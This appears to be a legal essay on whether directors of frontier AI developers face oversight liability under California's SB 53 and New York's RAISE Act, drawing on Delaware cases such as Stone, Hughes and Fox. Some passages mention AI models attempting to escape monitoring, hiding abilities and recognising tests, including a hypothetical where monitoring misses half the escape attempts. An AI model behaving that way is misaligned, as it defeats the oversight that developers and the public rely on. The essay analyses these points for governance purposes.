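Anthropic gave roughly that reason when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewrite removed that unilateral commitment.

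Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast the industry moves, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic kept a conditional version of the pause. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic acknowledges that it would seldom know this much about its competitors, so a breach would be hard to prove.

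According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Whether or not that's fair, Anthropic probably hadn't broken SB 53, because the pause commitment was in its voluntary policy and it had put its statutory commitments in the compliance framework two months earlier.

The law would have made little difference even if the binding framework had included the pause. SB 53 largely prevents companies from abandoning such commitments quietly, which Anthropic praised when it published its compliance framework, but it lets them do so publicly. Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy and discussed its reasons on the day the policy took effect, sooner than the statute requires.

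Developers' ability to weaken their own frameworks seriously limits the intermediate reading. Anthropic's board, for example, must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the directors of any developer study a proposal to weaken its binding framework, decide that the competitive benefits justify the added danger, and publish the change on time, they have made a lawful business decision. A shareholder challenging that decision would again have to argue about business risk.

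The order of events therefore matters. A developer that skips a promised test on Monday and deletes the promise on Friday still broke the law. It's less clear what happens if the board adopts the change on Monday, the company releases the model on Tuesday, and the public sees the new framework three weeks later. The 30-day publication period suggests that a developer may act on a change before publishing it. But the statutes require the developer to publish the framework it complies with, so a shareholder could argue that the version on the website binds the company until a new one replaces it. No court has decided this. Directors who got legal advice before the release would be fairly safe either way.

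Some companies will find it harder to change their safety frameworks without directors noticing. OpenAI says it will present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. A shareholder suing the business's own directors would have to show that those directors also knew about the change. Still, the procedure makes it difficult for managers to drop a safeguard before any director has a chance to object.

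### Will developers promise less?

A law that penalizes developers for breaking specific promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. Their lawyers will prefer "we may consult outside experts" to "two independent laboratories will test every model". If developers across the industry do this, the compliance duty could leave boards with less to oversee than when the promises were voluntary.

The best evidence of what changes is that Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a legally binding framework and a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond it. OpenAI's binding framework also looks looser than its Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. Under the Preparedness Framework, a high rating required safeguards before release. In the newer, binding document, OpenAI asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and doesn't assign a fixed set of safeguards to each tier.

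Other explanations are possible, however. Both companies wrote their legal frameworks to satisfy more than one government, and OpenAI's doubles as a summary for the European Union's code of practice. According to Anthropic, its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has its own threshold in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so the framework isn't simply a thinner copy of that policy. Some of the vagueness is also probably honesty about an immature science, since the voluntary policy contains plenty of hedging too. Anthropic wrote there that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be needed.

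Two companies' documents aren't enough to separate these causes. That would require comparing many frameworks from before and after the law and scoring how specific each commitment was. It seems likely that legal risk has encouraged developers to keep their most ambitious promises out of the binding document. It is less certain that legal risk has made those promises vaguer.

Regulators can push for more detailed frameworks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. New York's statute requires detail, so its regulator could reject a framework that consisted mostly of words like "appropriate".

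*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favours a different remedy. It contrasts SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislators first passed it, which required "reasonable" safety protocols and safeguards. Under such a standard, a developer would gain nothing by promising little, and directors would have an external measure of safety to oversee. New York later removed this kind of duty.

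Lawmakers could also make vagueness less attractive by punishing lies about compliance instead of failures to comply. In December 2025, Anthropic outlined a federal law that would require developers to publish a framework and make it illegal to lie about following it. The outline includes no penalty for breaking the framework and admitting it, so developers might make bolder promises. But if Congress passed such a law and overrode the state laws, the intermediate reading would lose its legal basis, because a developer could break its framework and admit it without breaking the law.

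### Could a framework be empty?

At the extreme, the incentive to promise little might lead a developer to publish a framework that has a paragraph on each of the ten required topics but commits it to nothing.

That document probably wouldn't satisfy either statute. A frontier AI framework must consist of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A statement that the company "takes safety seriously" isn't a protocol, because it gives nobody a procedure to follow. The developer must also "implement" the framework, which implies that it contains something to implement. California's instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would support this reading, because the judge would be interpreting a word in the text.

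The developer would reply that "to mitigate" describes the protocols' purpose, not how well they work. It could add that California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" mitigation. The definition probably rules out a framework with no safeguards but permits one with feeble safeguards, because even a filter that stops one dangerous request in ten reduces the risk a little.

Directors could be exposed to liability if the company's lawyers told them that its framework was too thin to count as one under the law, and they left it on the website to avoid making commitments. They would then be knowingly allowing a violation. They would not have this problem if the lawyers had approved the thin framework.

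### Facebook's privacy programme

Delaware's courts have already dealt with a company that had a legal duty to write a protective programme and keep to it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting 20-year order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required the company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, put it in writing, and have outside assessors check it every two years.

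In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

Shareholders brought a derivative suit against Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers, alleging that they had knowingly let Facebook go on sharing users' data in violation of the order. The shareholders also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that Zuckerberg had sold shares while knowing about the privacy problems. The oversight claim closely resembles the intermediate reading. Privacy was part of Facebook's business model, and how much data to share would normally be a business decision, but the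 order had made some of those decisions unlawful.

Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss the case in May 2023. At that stage he had to assume the shareholders' factual allegations were true, and he found that they supported a claim that the defendants had acted in bad faith. He ruled orally, so the decision carries less weight as precedent than a written opinion would.

This $8 billion suit settled on the second day of its trial in 2025, before Zuckerberg had testified, and the defendants' side later agreed to pay $190 million. Chancellor McCormick never decided whether the directors had knowingly allowed Facebook to break the order. The litigation is therefore good evidence that a claim like this can survive a motion to dismiss and produce a large settlement, but not of how a judge would rule after hearing the directors' side.

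An AI developer's shareholder would have a harder case in some ways than Facebook's shareholders had. The FTC required Facebook to have a programme reasonably designed to deal with privacy risks, so Facebook could revise the programme only if it stayed reasonable. AI developers face no such minimum. The FTC's order also named Facebook and followed an investigation into its past conduct, so its directors could hardly say they hadn't noticed it. But an AI developer's directors might plausibly have missed a commitment in an appendix.

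On the other hand, a judge would have to weigh a lot of evidence to decide whether a privacy programme was "reasonable", and Facebook's directors could cite the outside assessments as a reason for thinking it was. It is much easier to decide whether a company kept a promise to run a particular test before release. If the directors knew the company had skipped the test, they couldn't defend themselves by saying its safety programme was reasonable overall.

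## Can a board check the reports without checking the risk?

A shareholder can also argue, without pointing to any broken promise in the framework, that a board overseeing the documents must oversee the risk they describe. On this argument, directors can't make sure that their company describes catastrophic risk truthfully unless they have some idea how large the risk is, just as a restaurant chain can't print an accurate calorie count until somebody has measured the burger.

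The argument is persuasive about what a board has to find out, but much weaker about how much risk the board is then allowed to accept.

### Before the company calls the risk low

Both statutes excuse a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith, which depends on what the developer believed, and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, which depends on the information the developer had.

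How much evidence it needs depends on what it wants to say, as these invented statements illustrate:

| What the company publishes | What somebody has to check first |
|---|---|
| "We tested the model for biological weapons risk before release" | Whether the tests took place |
| "Our filters blocked 98% of dangerous requests in testing" | Whether the figure is right, and whether the test requests resembled real ones |
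| "The risk that this model contributes to a catastrophe is low" | What the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and what the tests might have missed |

A board can confirm from a log that the developer ran its tests, but judging whether the overall risk is low requires studying the danger itself. Developers also have strong reasons to say that the risk is low, since customers and governments want reassurance.

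Safeguards can also fail without the company noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. It also retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Suppose a developer in that position had told the public during those eleven months that its filters were fully working. It would have met the good faith condition because it believed the statement. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on factors such as how often anyone checked that the filters were running.

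The exception concerns the company's statement and does not mention the board. If the company's scientists checked the evidence properly, the statement could be reasonable even if no director had looked at the evidence. If the statement was unreasonable, the company could owe a penalty even if no director had acted in bad faith. A shareholder suing the directors would still have to show that they knew the statement was baseless, or that they had made no real effort to set up a way of finding out.

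To rely on the exception, a board probably doesn't have to settle the scientific question itself. But it does need to know more than whether the report went out on time. It needs to know that someone competent checks the evidence for important claims before the company publishes them, and that contrary results would reach the directors.

### Warnings from the safety staff

California law determines some of what companies must tell their directors. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, companies must give officers and directors quarterly reports that include the safety staff's anonymous warnings and the company's responses to them. The company need not share a warning with a director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

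The California Legislature mentioned a company's directors only in the part of SB 53 that covers this reporting channel. Employees can use the channel to report a violation of the Act or to warn that a catastrophic risk has put the public in "specific and substantial danger". An employee who reports a danger must believe in good faith that it exists, but doesn't need to think that anybody has broken the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response.

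At least some information about the danger itself is therefore supposed to reach the board, whatever the company has published. Directors who arranged never to see these warnings would find it hard to claim that they had tried in good faith to oversee the company. But the section doesn't tell directors what to do about a warning or set a level of danger at which they must act.

A warning can still help a shareholder prove what the directors knew. Marriott's directors escaped liability largely because nobody could show that they knew about a violation. An AI developer's directors would find it harder to use that defence if the papers for their March meeting included a warning.

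Suppose the company has told the public that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by its models to escape. An employee then reports that the monitoring missed half the attempts in last month's tests. Weak monitoring isn't illegal in itself, unless the framework promised something better. But directors who read the report have good reason to think the company's public statement is false. If they let the company keep repeating the statement for months without asking anyone to investigate, a shareholder could bring a red-flags claim based on the false-statement ban. The shareholder wouldn't have to persuade a judge that boards must oversee business risk.

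The company might reply that the law bans making false statements but doesn't require it to take down an old statement that has become false. That defense may work, since neither half of the ban mentions corrections, but it would fail once an executive repeated the claim in an interview.

Abrams expected that after an incident, plaintiffs would look for such differences by comparing a developer's disclosures with what its board knew. The quarterly reports would be an obvious place to start. Any that reach the state are exempt from public records requests, but that doesn't stop a shareholder from asking the company for its board papers.

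New York has no equivalent channel. As Cooley notes, the employee protections that legislators deleted from the RAISE Act had covered even contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. Most large frontier developers will still have to run the channel California requires, but employees in a New York office may not be able to rely on it. SB 53 doesn't say how far it applies outside California, and the state's courts generally presume that its laws apply only within the state.

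### A bank that didn't report its suspicions

A duty to report can require a company to examine a danger. American banks, for example, must file a report with the Treasury when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money from illegal activities. To do this, a bank has to examine what its customers are doing.

AmSouth was a bank with about 600 branches in the southeastern United States. In 2000 a lawyer named Louis Hamric and an investment adviser named Victor Nance asked a Tennessee branch to hold accounts for investors in a business venture, which they said would build medical clinics overseas. It was a Ponzi scheme, and more than forty of Nance's clients had put money into it. At least one AmSouth employee suspected Hamric that year, but the bank didn't file its suspicious activity reports on time. The scheme collapsed in March 2002,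 when the investors' monthly interest payments didn't arrive.

AmSouth paid a $40 million fine and $10 million in civil penalties in 2004. Two shareholders sued its directors to recover the money, and in that case, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty.

The directors won. The shareholders conceded that the board had received no red flags, so they had to argue that it had failed to set up a reporting system at all. But their complaint relied on a report that described such a system, written by the accounting firm KPMG after regulators ordered an independent review of the bank's controls. The system included an officer in charge of compliance with the reporting law, a department of nineteen people under that officer, yearly presentations to the board, and quarterly oversight by the board's audit committee. It had plainly failed in this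 instance, but the court wrote that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

The Treasury's enforcement agency had concluded that AmSouth's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", but the claim still failed. If New York's regulator criticises an AI developer's board in similar words, a shareholder can quote the criticism but will still have to prove bad faith.

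*Stone* gives an AI developer's shareholders some help. AmSouth had to examine suspicious transactions in order to report them, so its directors had to make sure the bank had people and procedures for doing so. By analogy, an AI developer's board would need to make sure somebody assesses catastrophic risk properly before the company reports on it. But *Stone* also creates a serious difficulty for shareholders, because the judges looked at whether the directors had set up a reasonable system for spotting and reporting suspicious activity, not whether they had done enough to keep swindlers out of the bank. A developer with a safety officer, a well-staffed department and quarterly committee reviews would look a lot like AmSouth, even if its published risk assessment turned out to be badly wrong.

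The comparison also makes the shareholder's case look slightly stronger than it is, because the bank had to do more than report. The law required it to run an adequate programme against money laundering, and regulators found that it had violated that duty too. The closest duty in the AI statutes is to follow the framework, whose contents the developer mostly chooses.

### An audit committee that hardly met

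Directors can also have a reporting system that is too limited to satisfy their duty of oversight. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a shareholder sued the directors of Kandi Technologies, a Delaware corporation based in China. The shareholder accused them of failing to oversee the company's financial reporting, particularly its deals with related parties, such as businesses owned by its managers or their families.

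Kandi had serious warning signs. One of its five largest customers belonged to the chief executive's son, and Kandi recorded sales to that customer under another name. An auditor told the audit committee it had found $3 million of the company's cash in an employee's personal bank account. In March 2014 Kandi publicly admitted that its controls were weak and promised to fix them.

The audit committee then met twice that May, for 45 minutes and 40 minutes. It didn't meet again until the following March, when it had to approve an annual report, and that meeting lasted 50 minutes. A meeting a year later lasted 30 minutes. Two weeks after that meeting, the committee approved in writing more than $42 million of deals with a related party, which managers had described at the meeting as mainly battery sales. In March 2017 Kandi announced that investors couldn't rely on its financial statements since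 2014.

Vice Chancellor Laster let the claim proceed. The directors pointed out that Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and a code of ethics, but he thought the complaint supported an inference that they had made no good faith effort to do their jobs. Delaware's statute lets directors rely in good faith on reports from managers and experts, but Laster wrote that *Caremark* requires some monitoring by the board, "not blind deference to and complete dependence on management". Kandi's directors had kept trusting managers who had already shown that they couldn't report related-party deals accurately.

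Missing documents hurt the directors too. Before suing, the shareholder had asked to inspect Kandi's records, and the company agreed that anything it didn't hand over either didn't exist or was legally privileged. Kandi never produced the procedures for reviewing related-party deals that the committee had supposedly discussed, so Laster inferred that the committee hadn't received or reviewed them. An AI developer's board that questions a risk assessment would be wise to keep a record of doing so.

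*Hughes* is probably the best Delaware support for the idea that overseeing reports means overseeing what is in them. Laster criticised the committee for approving faulty accounts and for having no system of its own to monitor the related-party deals. The committee couldn't have known whether the accounts were right without knowing about the deals. An AI developer's directors would be in a similar position if they learned that earlier risk reports had been unreliable and then approved a year of reports in one half-hour meeting.

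But the case also shows that a shareholder can sue over a company's reporting without challenging the risks the business takes. According to the complaint, Kandi had structured its business to benefit from Chinese government subsidies for makers of electric vehicles and from separate subsidies for buyers. The government decided in September 2016 to phase the subsidies out. Depending on them so heavily was arguably riskier than anything in the accounts, but the shareholder sued over the company's controls and accounting, so Laster didn't have to consider whether that dependence was sensible.

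The directors argued that they had caused no harm, since the corrected accounts left Kandi's net income unchanged. Laster held that the cost of redoing the accounts, the damage to Kandi's reputation and the expense of the resulting lawsuits were enough harm for the claim to continue. An AI developer could similarly be harmed by a false report even if the concealed danger never led to a disaster.

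Lawyers have warned against reading too much into the decision. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Three Is Not A Trend* (2020) argues that it didn't change the law, and that Kandi's audit committee behaved nothing like the vast majority of audit committees. That seems right, and the boards of the leading AI developers likely spend more time on safety than Kandi's committee spent on its accounts, so most claims about their reports will probably look more like *Stone*.

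### An accurate report of a high risk

A board may do everything *Hughes* could require and still approve something very dangerous. Suppose a developer's safety team estimates a 2% chance that a new model will help cause a catastrophe within a year. The directors question the team for an afternoon, commission a second opinion, and learn that the estimate is sound. The company publishes the figure in its transparency report and releases the model the same day.

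The statement is true, so nobody needs the exception for reasonable mistakes. The directors checked the risk in order to check the report. If the framework permits the release, they haven't ignored any violation of the AI statutes, because a duty to describe a risk accurately doesn't require the risk to be low.

Checking the reports may require directors to measure the risk, but a shareholder would need some other rule to argue that a 2% risk was too high. This is the main weakness in the argument that overseeing the reports means overseeing the risk. The SolarWinds decision made much the same distinction between disclosing a danger and managing it.

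The disclosure might restrain the company anyway. Few chief executives would want to publish that figure, and directors who had seen it might well refuse to approve the release. A developer that would rather publish a reassuring statement has to make it true, or at least reasonable, and the honest way to do that is to reduce the danger. These are good reasons for having a disclosure law, but they don't make the directors liable if the company publishes the figure and goes ahead with the release.

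### When the conclusion is better than the argument

No large developer has published anything as alarming as that 2%. The harder cases will involve a company that says its risk is low, and may be right, but can't fully support the claim.

For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

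In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) presented the verdict of METR, an evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

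If a car has never crashed, mainly because its engine is too weak to go fast, you can learn little about its brakes from its safety record. The record is accurate, but a manufacturer who used it to advertise the brakes would be misleading people, and would have a problem after fitting a bigger engine.

The ban on false statements covers statements about both the size of a catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so a judge would probably consider the two separately. It would be very hard to show that Anthropic's conclusion about the size of the risk was false. Outside reviewers with access to the unpublished version agreed with the conclusion, and it could be true even if the argument for it was inadequate.

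Anthropic's statements about its monitoring are more open to challenge. If a company publishes the encouraging evidence about a safeguard but withholds the discouraging evidence, it could mislead readers even if every sentence it publishes is true. SB 53's permission to redact covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its voluntary policy, so it isn't clear that the permission covers them. Even if it does, permission to omit information may not excuse a false impression created by what remains.

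Anthropic would still have a strong defence. In its report's limitations section, it concedes that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. It gave outsiders the internal version of the report and let them publish a critical review. It could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They also describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. On these facts, Anthropic's statements look reasonable under the circumstances, and the review is much better evidence that its argument was weak than that it was misleading.

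A court would also struggle to decide what counts as reasonable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Kandi's accounts could be checked against accounting rules, which the company eventually had to admit it hadn't followed. No comparable rules define a "low" risk of misalignment, so it is hard for an attorney general to prove that a claim of "low" risk is false, and harder still for a shareholder to prove that directors knew it was.

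More specific statements are easier to test. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a developer wrote such a threshold into its statutory framework and then wrongly denied that a model had crossed it, the denial could mislead people about its compliance as well as the risk.

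Directors who receive a review like METR's don't have to agree with it, and they could reasonably ask the company's own scientists to respond. But they now know where the evidence is thin. In May, METR (2026) had criticised part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and it expected the company to revise the public version in response. A board that made sure of such a revision would have little to fear from a Caremark claim. It would be much more exposed if it read the criticism, learned from its own staff that it was correct, and still approved the same unqualified claims about monitoring for the next model, because it would then be hard to call those claims a reasonable mistake.

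## Does any other law make the underlying harm a legal matter?

Suppose the developer that disclosed a 2% risk releases its model, and the catastrophe happens. It followed its framework and described the danger truthfully, so it owes no penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The families of the dead can still sue it under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people recover money from those who wrongfully injure them. A shareholder could then argue that the release was illegal and that the directors who approved it let the company break the law.

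### What the AI statutes leave alone

California's SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contains the same words. A developer therefore can't defeat a tort suit merely by showing that it published every document on time.

But if a state's tort law doesn't make developers responsible for what their customers do, neither statute changes that. New York's statute also preserves a large frontier developer's defence that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That would help most in a misuse case, where the developer can blame the attacker.

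Victims would mainly rely on negligence and product liability. In a negligence case, they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused their injuries by failing to take reasonable care. In a product liability case, they have to show that a defective product injured them, and the seller is sometimes liable even if it was careful.

### The Massey rule

Illegality matters so much to shareholders because of a rule that Delaware lawyers associate with Massey Energy, a coal company. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers, according to *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, a case summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Shareholders accused the company's directors and officers of failing to monitor mine safety.

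In 2011, Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, found that Massey shareholders had probably stated a Caremark claim over the company's compliance with federal safety regulations (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2011). He wrote that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware corporation "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by ...", which Laster (2024) later quoted in *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*.

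Lawyers now call a suit based on this rule a Massey claim. The shareholder alleges that directors or officers decided to break the law, or consciously let the company break it. Direct proof is rare because, as Laster put it, "sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad-faith decisions", so judges usually infer the decision from a pattern of conduct, such as repeatedly ignoring warnings or making cosmetic fixes.

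Massey's shareholders never won a judgment. Strine declined to block the company's merger with a competitor, and shareholders who give up their shares in a merger generally lose the right to pursue a derivative claim. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit for that reason in 2017 (*In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*). An AI developer's shareholders could lose their claim the same way if a rival bought the company after a disaster.

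### Fox News and the voting machines

Massey had allegedly violated safety regulations, but an AI developer's shareholder who relies on tort law needs the rule to cover judge-made law too. A case about Fox News is the best authority that it does.

Fox News called the presidential election for Joe Biden on November 7, 2020. Its primetime audience fell by 37% in the week after election day. From November 8, its hosts and guests promoted claims that Dominion Voting Systems' machines had illegally switched votes from Donald Trump to Biden. Dominion sued for defamation. The network's parent company, Fox Corporation, settled for $787.5 million in April 2023, on the morning the trial was due to start. Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2025) calls this the largest settlement in a defamation case.

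Fox's shareholders then sued Rupert Murdoch, his son Lachlan and other directors and officers to recover the company's losses. On December 27, 2024, Laster refused to dismiss the case. He found that the complaint supported an inference that Rupert Murdoch knew the stories were false and let them air to win back viewers. Murdoch had watched a press conference by two of Trump's lawyers and texted, "Really crazy stuff. And damaging." He later testified that he had seen no evidence of fraud by Dominion and that he could have kept one of the lawyers off the network.

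Laster acknowledged that Delaware's oversight cases had generally involved violations of statutes or regulations. But he wrote that the common law is "just as much 'the law'" as a statute, especially when the doctrine is as well established as defamation. Negligence is also well established, so a shareholder of an AI developer can reasonably cite his statement.

It is weaker authority than it looks, though, because the defendants hadn't disputed the point, so Laster didn't have to answer any arguments against it. He also didn't decide whether a board must monitor the company's exposure to tort claims. The shareholders had accused the outside directors of ignoring red flags and failing to set up systems to limit the risk of defamation. Laster let those claims continue without assessing their merits, because they arose from the same facts as the claim against Murdoch.

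Nobody has yet decided whether the accusations against Murdoch are true. To sue on Fox's behalf, the shareholders needed to disqualify at least four of its eight directors from deciding whether the company should sue, and Laster found exactly four. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David later took over the case. In April 2025, she wrote that "allegations are not evidence" and allowed the defendants to seek an early ruling on whether one of the four, Jacques Nasser, was in fact too close to Murdoch to be impartial (*In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*, David 2025).

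The two sides then argued for more than a year over what evidence the shareholders could see. On September 18, 2026, David ordered Fox to hand over hundreds of documents. NPR's *Judge orders Fox to hand over hundreds of documents in shareholders' case* (2026) reports that the case will probably go to trial if the documents show that Nasser wasn't independent. If he was independent, it will probably end without a ruling on what Murdoch knew.

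### Knowing about a risk

Going from defamation to an AI disaster is a large step. Because the case against Fox News involved a public figure, Dominion had to prove that the network knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Someone who knowingly lets a network broadcast damaging lies about a company knows most of what makes the broadcast unlawful.

A company can be negligent without anyone there realising it. A jury usually decides after the accident whether the company took reasonable care, based on how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how much it would have cost to prevent. Directors who approve a release with a 2% risk of catastrophe know that the model is dangerous, but they don't necessarily know that a jury would call the release unreasonable. Nobody has a negligence claim on the day of the release, because the model hasn't hurt anyone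 yet.

Knowing that a business will probably cause some torts can't be enough for a Massey claim. A large car manufacturer can be almost certain that some of next year's cars will have a defect that injures somebody, and that it will have to pay compensation, but its directors haven't decided to break the law by staying in business. If they had, no board could lawfully make cars. Product liability fits the rule especially badly where the company can be liable without fault.

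If every negligent injury by a company also counted as lawbreaking by its directors, shareholders could hold directors liable for ordinary carelessness after almost any accident. The business judgment rule protects directors from that liability, and a passage quoted in the law review article *Duty of Care and Business Judgment* describes this protection as the one thing about the rule on which everyone agrees.

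The Fox defendants made a version of the argument about risk, saying that knowing a story was false didn't amount to knowing that the company would be liable for defamation. Laster agreed that falsity alone isn't enough, but thought the defamatory character of these stories was "self-evident". An AI developer's directors would often have a stronger argument, because experts disagree about which safeguards are reasonable and how to test them.

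Some cases would be much closer to Fox. Suppose engineers tell the board that the filter against pathogen design has stopped working and that they could repair it in an hour. The company's lawyers advise that leaving it broken would be plainly negligent, but the directors do so because the repair would interrupt a profitable launch. An attacker uses the model that weekend. These directors knew both that the model was dangerous and that the company was behaving wrongfully.

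They could reply that tort law only makes a company pay for the injuries it causes, so a board is free to decide that the payments are worth it. The shareholder would answer that people have a legal duty not to injure others carelessly, and that paying afterwards doesn't make a deliberate breach lawful. Laster's sentence about the common law fits the shareholder's answer better. But he was dealing with alleged lies rather than risks, so applying his reasoning here would extend it.

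Tort law can most likely make a company's conduct count as illegal if its directors knew the conduct was indefensible, but not if they made a debatable judgment about an uncertain danger. This is an inference, because no Delaware court has decided such a case about AI.

### A broken framework as evidence of negligence

A developer's published framework could help victims prove negligence. If the framework sets a threshold for when a model could help someone make biological weapons, the developer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. If the developer also broke a promise about safeguards, victims could argue that it failed to take the precautions it had itself considered reasonable.

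American courts often let juries consider a company's breach of its own safety rules, though the breach doesn't usually decide the case. New York's courts disregard internal rules that demand more than reasonable care, because otherwise a company could become easier to sue by setting itself a high standard.

The victims could add that both legislatures described creating, using and publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice". Juries may treat common industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable. But this finding only covers having and using a framework, so it does little to show whether a particular filter or test was necessary.

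Frameworks also differ from ordinary company rules because the AI statutes require developers to follow them. In many states, violating a safety statute can establish negligence or create a presumption of it, if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. California has such a presumption. A developer would object that SB 53 is a transparency law and that only the attorney general can seek its penalties. The objection would be stronger in New York, where the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. But a plaintiff who uses a violation as evidence of negligence isn't suing under the Act. A jury would probably hear that the developer violated its framework, though the judge might not tell it to presume negligence.

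The victims would also have to connect the breach to their injuries. A skipped cybersecurity test wouldn't help them prove that the company negligently enabled a biological attack.

This evidence adds less to a shareholder's suit against the directors. If the directors knew that the company was breaking its framework, they were already letting it violate the AI statutes. If they didn't know, a jury's finding of negligence years later can't show that they acted in bad faith. The directors could even cite the framework as a sign of reasonable care if the company kept every promise in it.

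### Suits against AI developers

Courts have only begun to decide how tort law applies to AI models. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability and negligence claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle. The ruling helps victims answer the objection that software isn't a product, but it didn't decide whether the company had been negligent.

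In a pending case closer to catastrophic misuse, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept such arguments, a shareholder may have no tort to rely on in a misuse case. The arguments would help a developer much less if its own model caused the harm while evading its control, because there would be no outsider's plan to discover.

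Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. These are accusations, and directors who hear about them don't yet know that the company has done anything unlawful. They also don't involve harm on the scale that the AI statutes call catastrophic.

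California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could affect directors more directly. If the judge required particular safeguards for testing models, OpenAI would have a specific legal duty to use them, much as Facebook had to follow the FTC's privacy order. Directors who knowingly let the company disobey would face a straightforward Massey claim, and the shareholder wouldn't have to prove that the testing was negligent.

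### Duties to the public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their boards also have a duty that Alphabet's and Meta's don't. Delaware's corporation statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. People whom a model might kill are materially affected, so directors can't properly consider only profit when deciding whether to release it.

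But the statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give those people. It protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflicting interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Directors who studied the 2% risk and concluded that the model's medical benefits justified it might well meet that test. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not, by that alone, acted in bad faith under the charter clause that limits damages.

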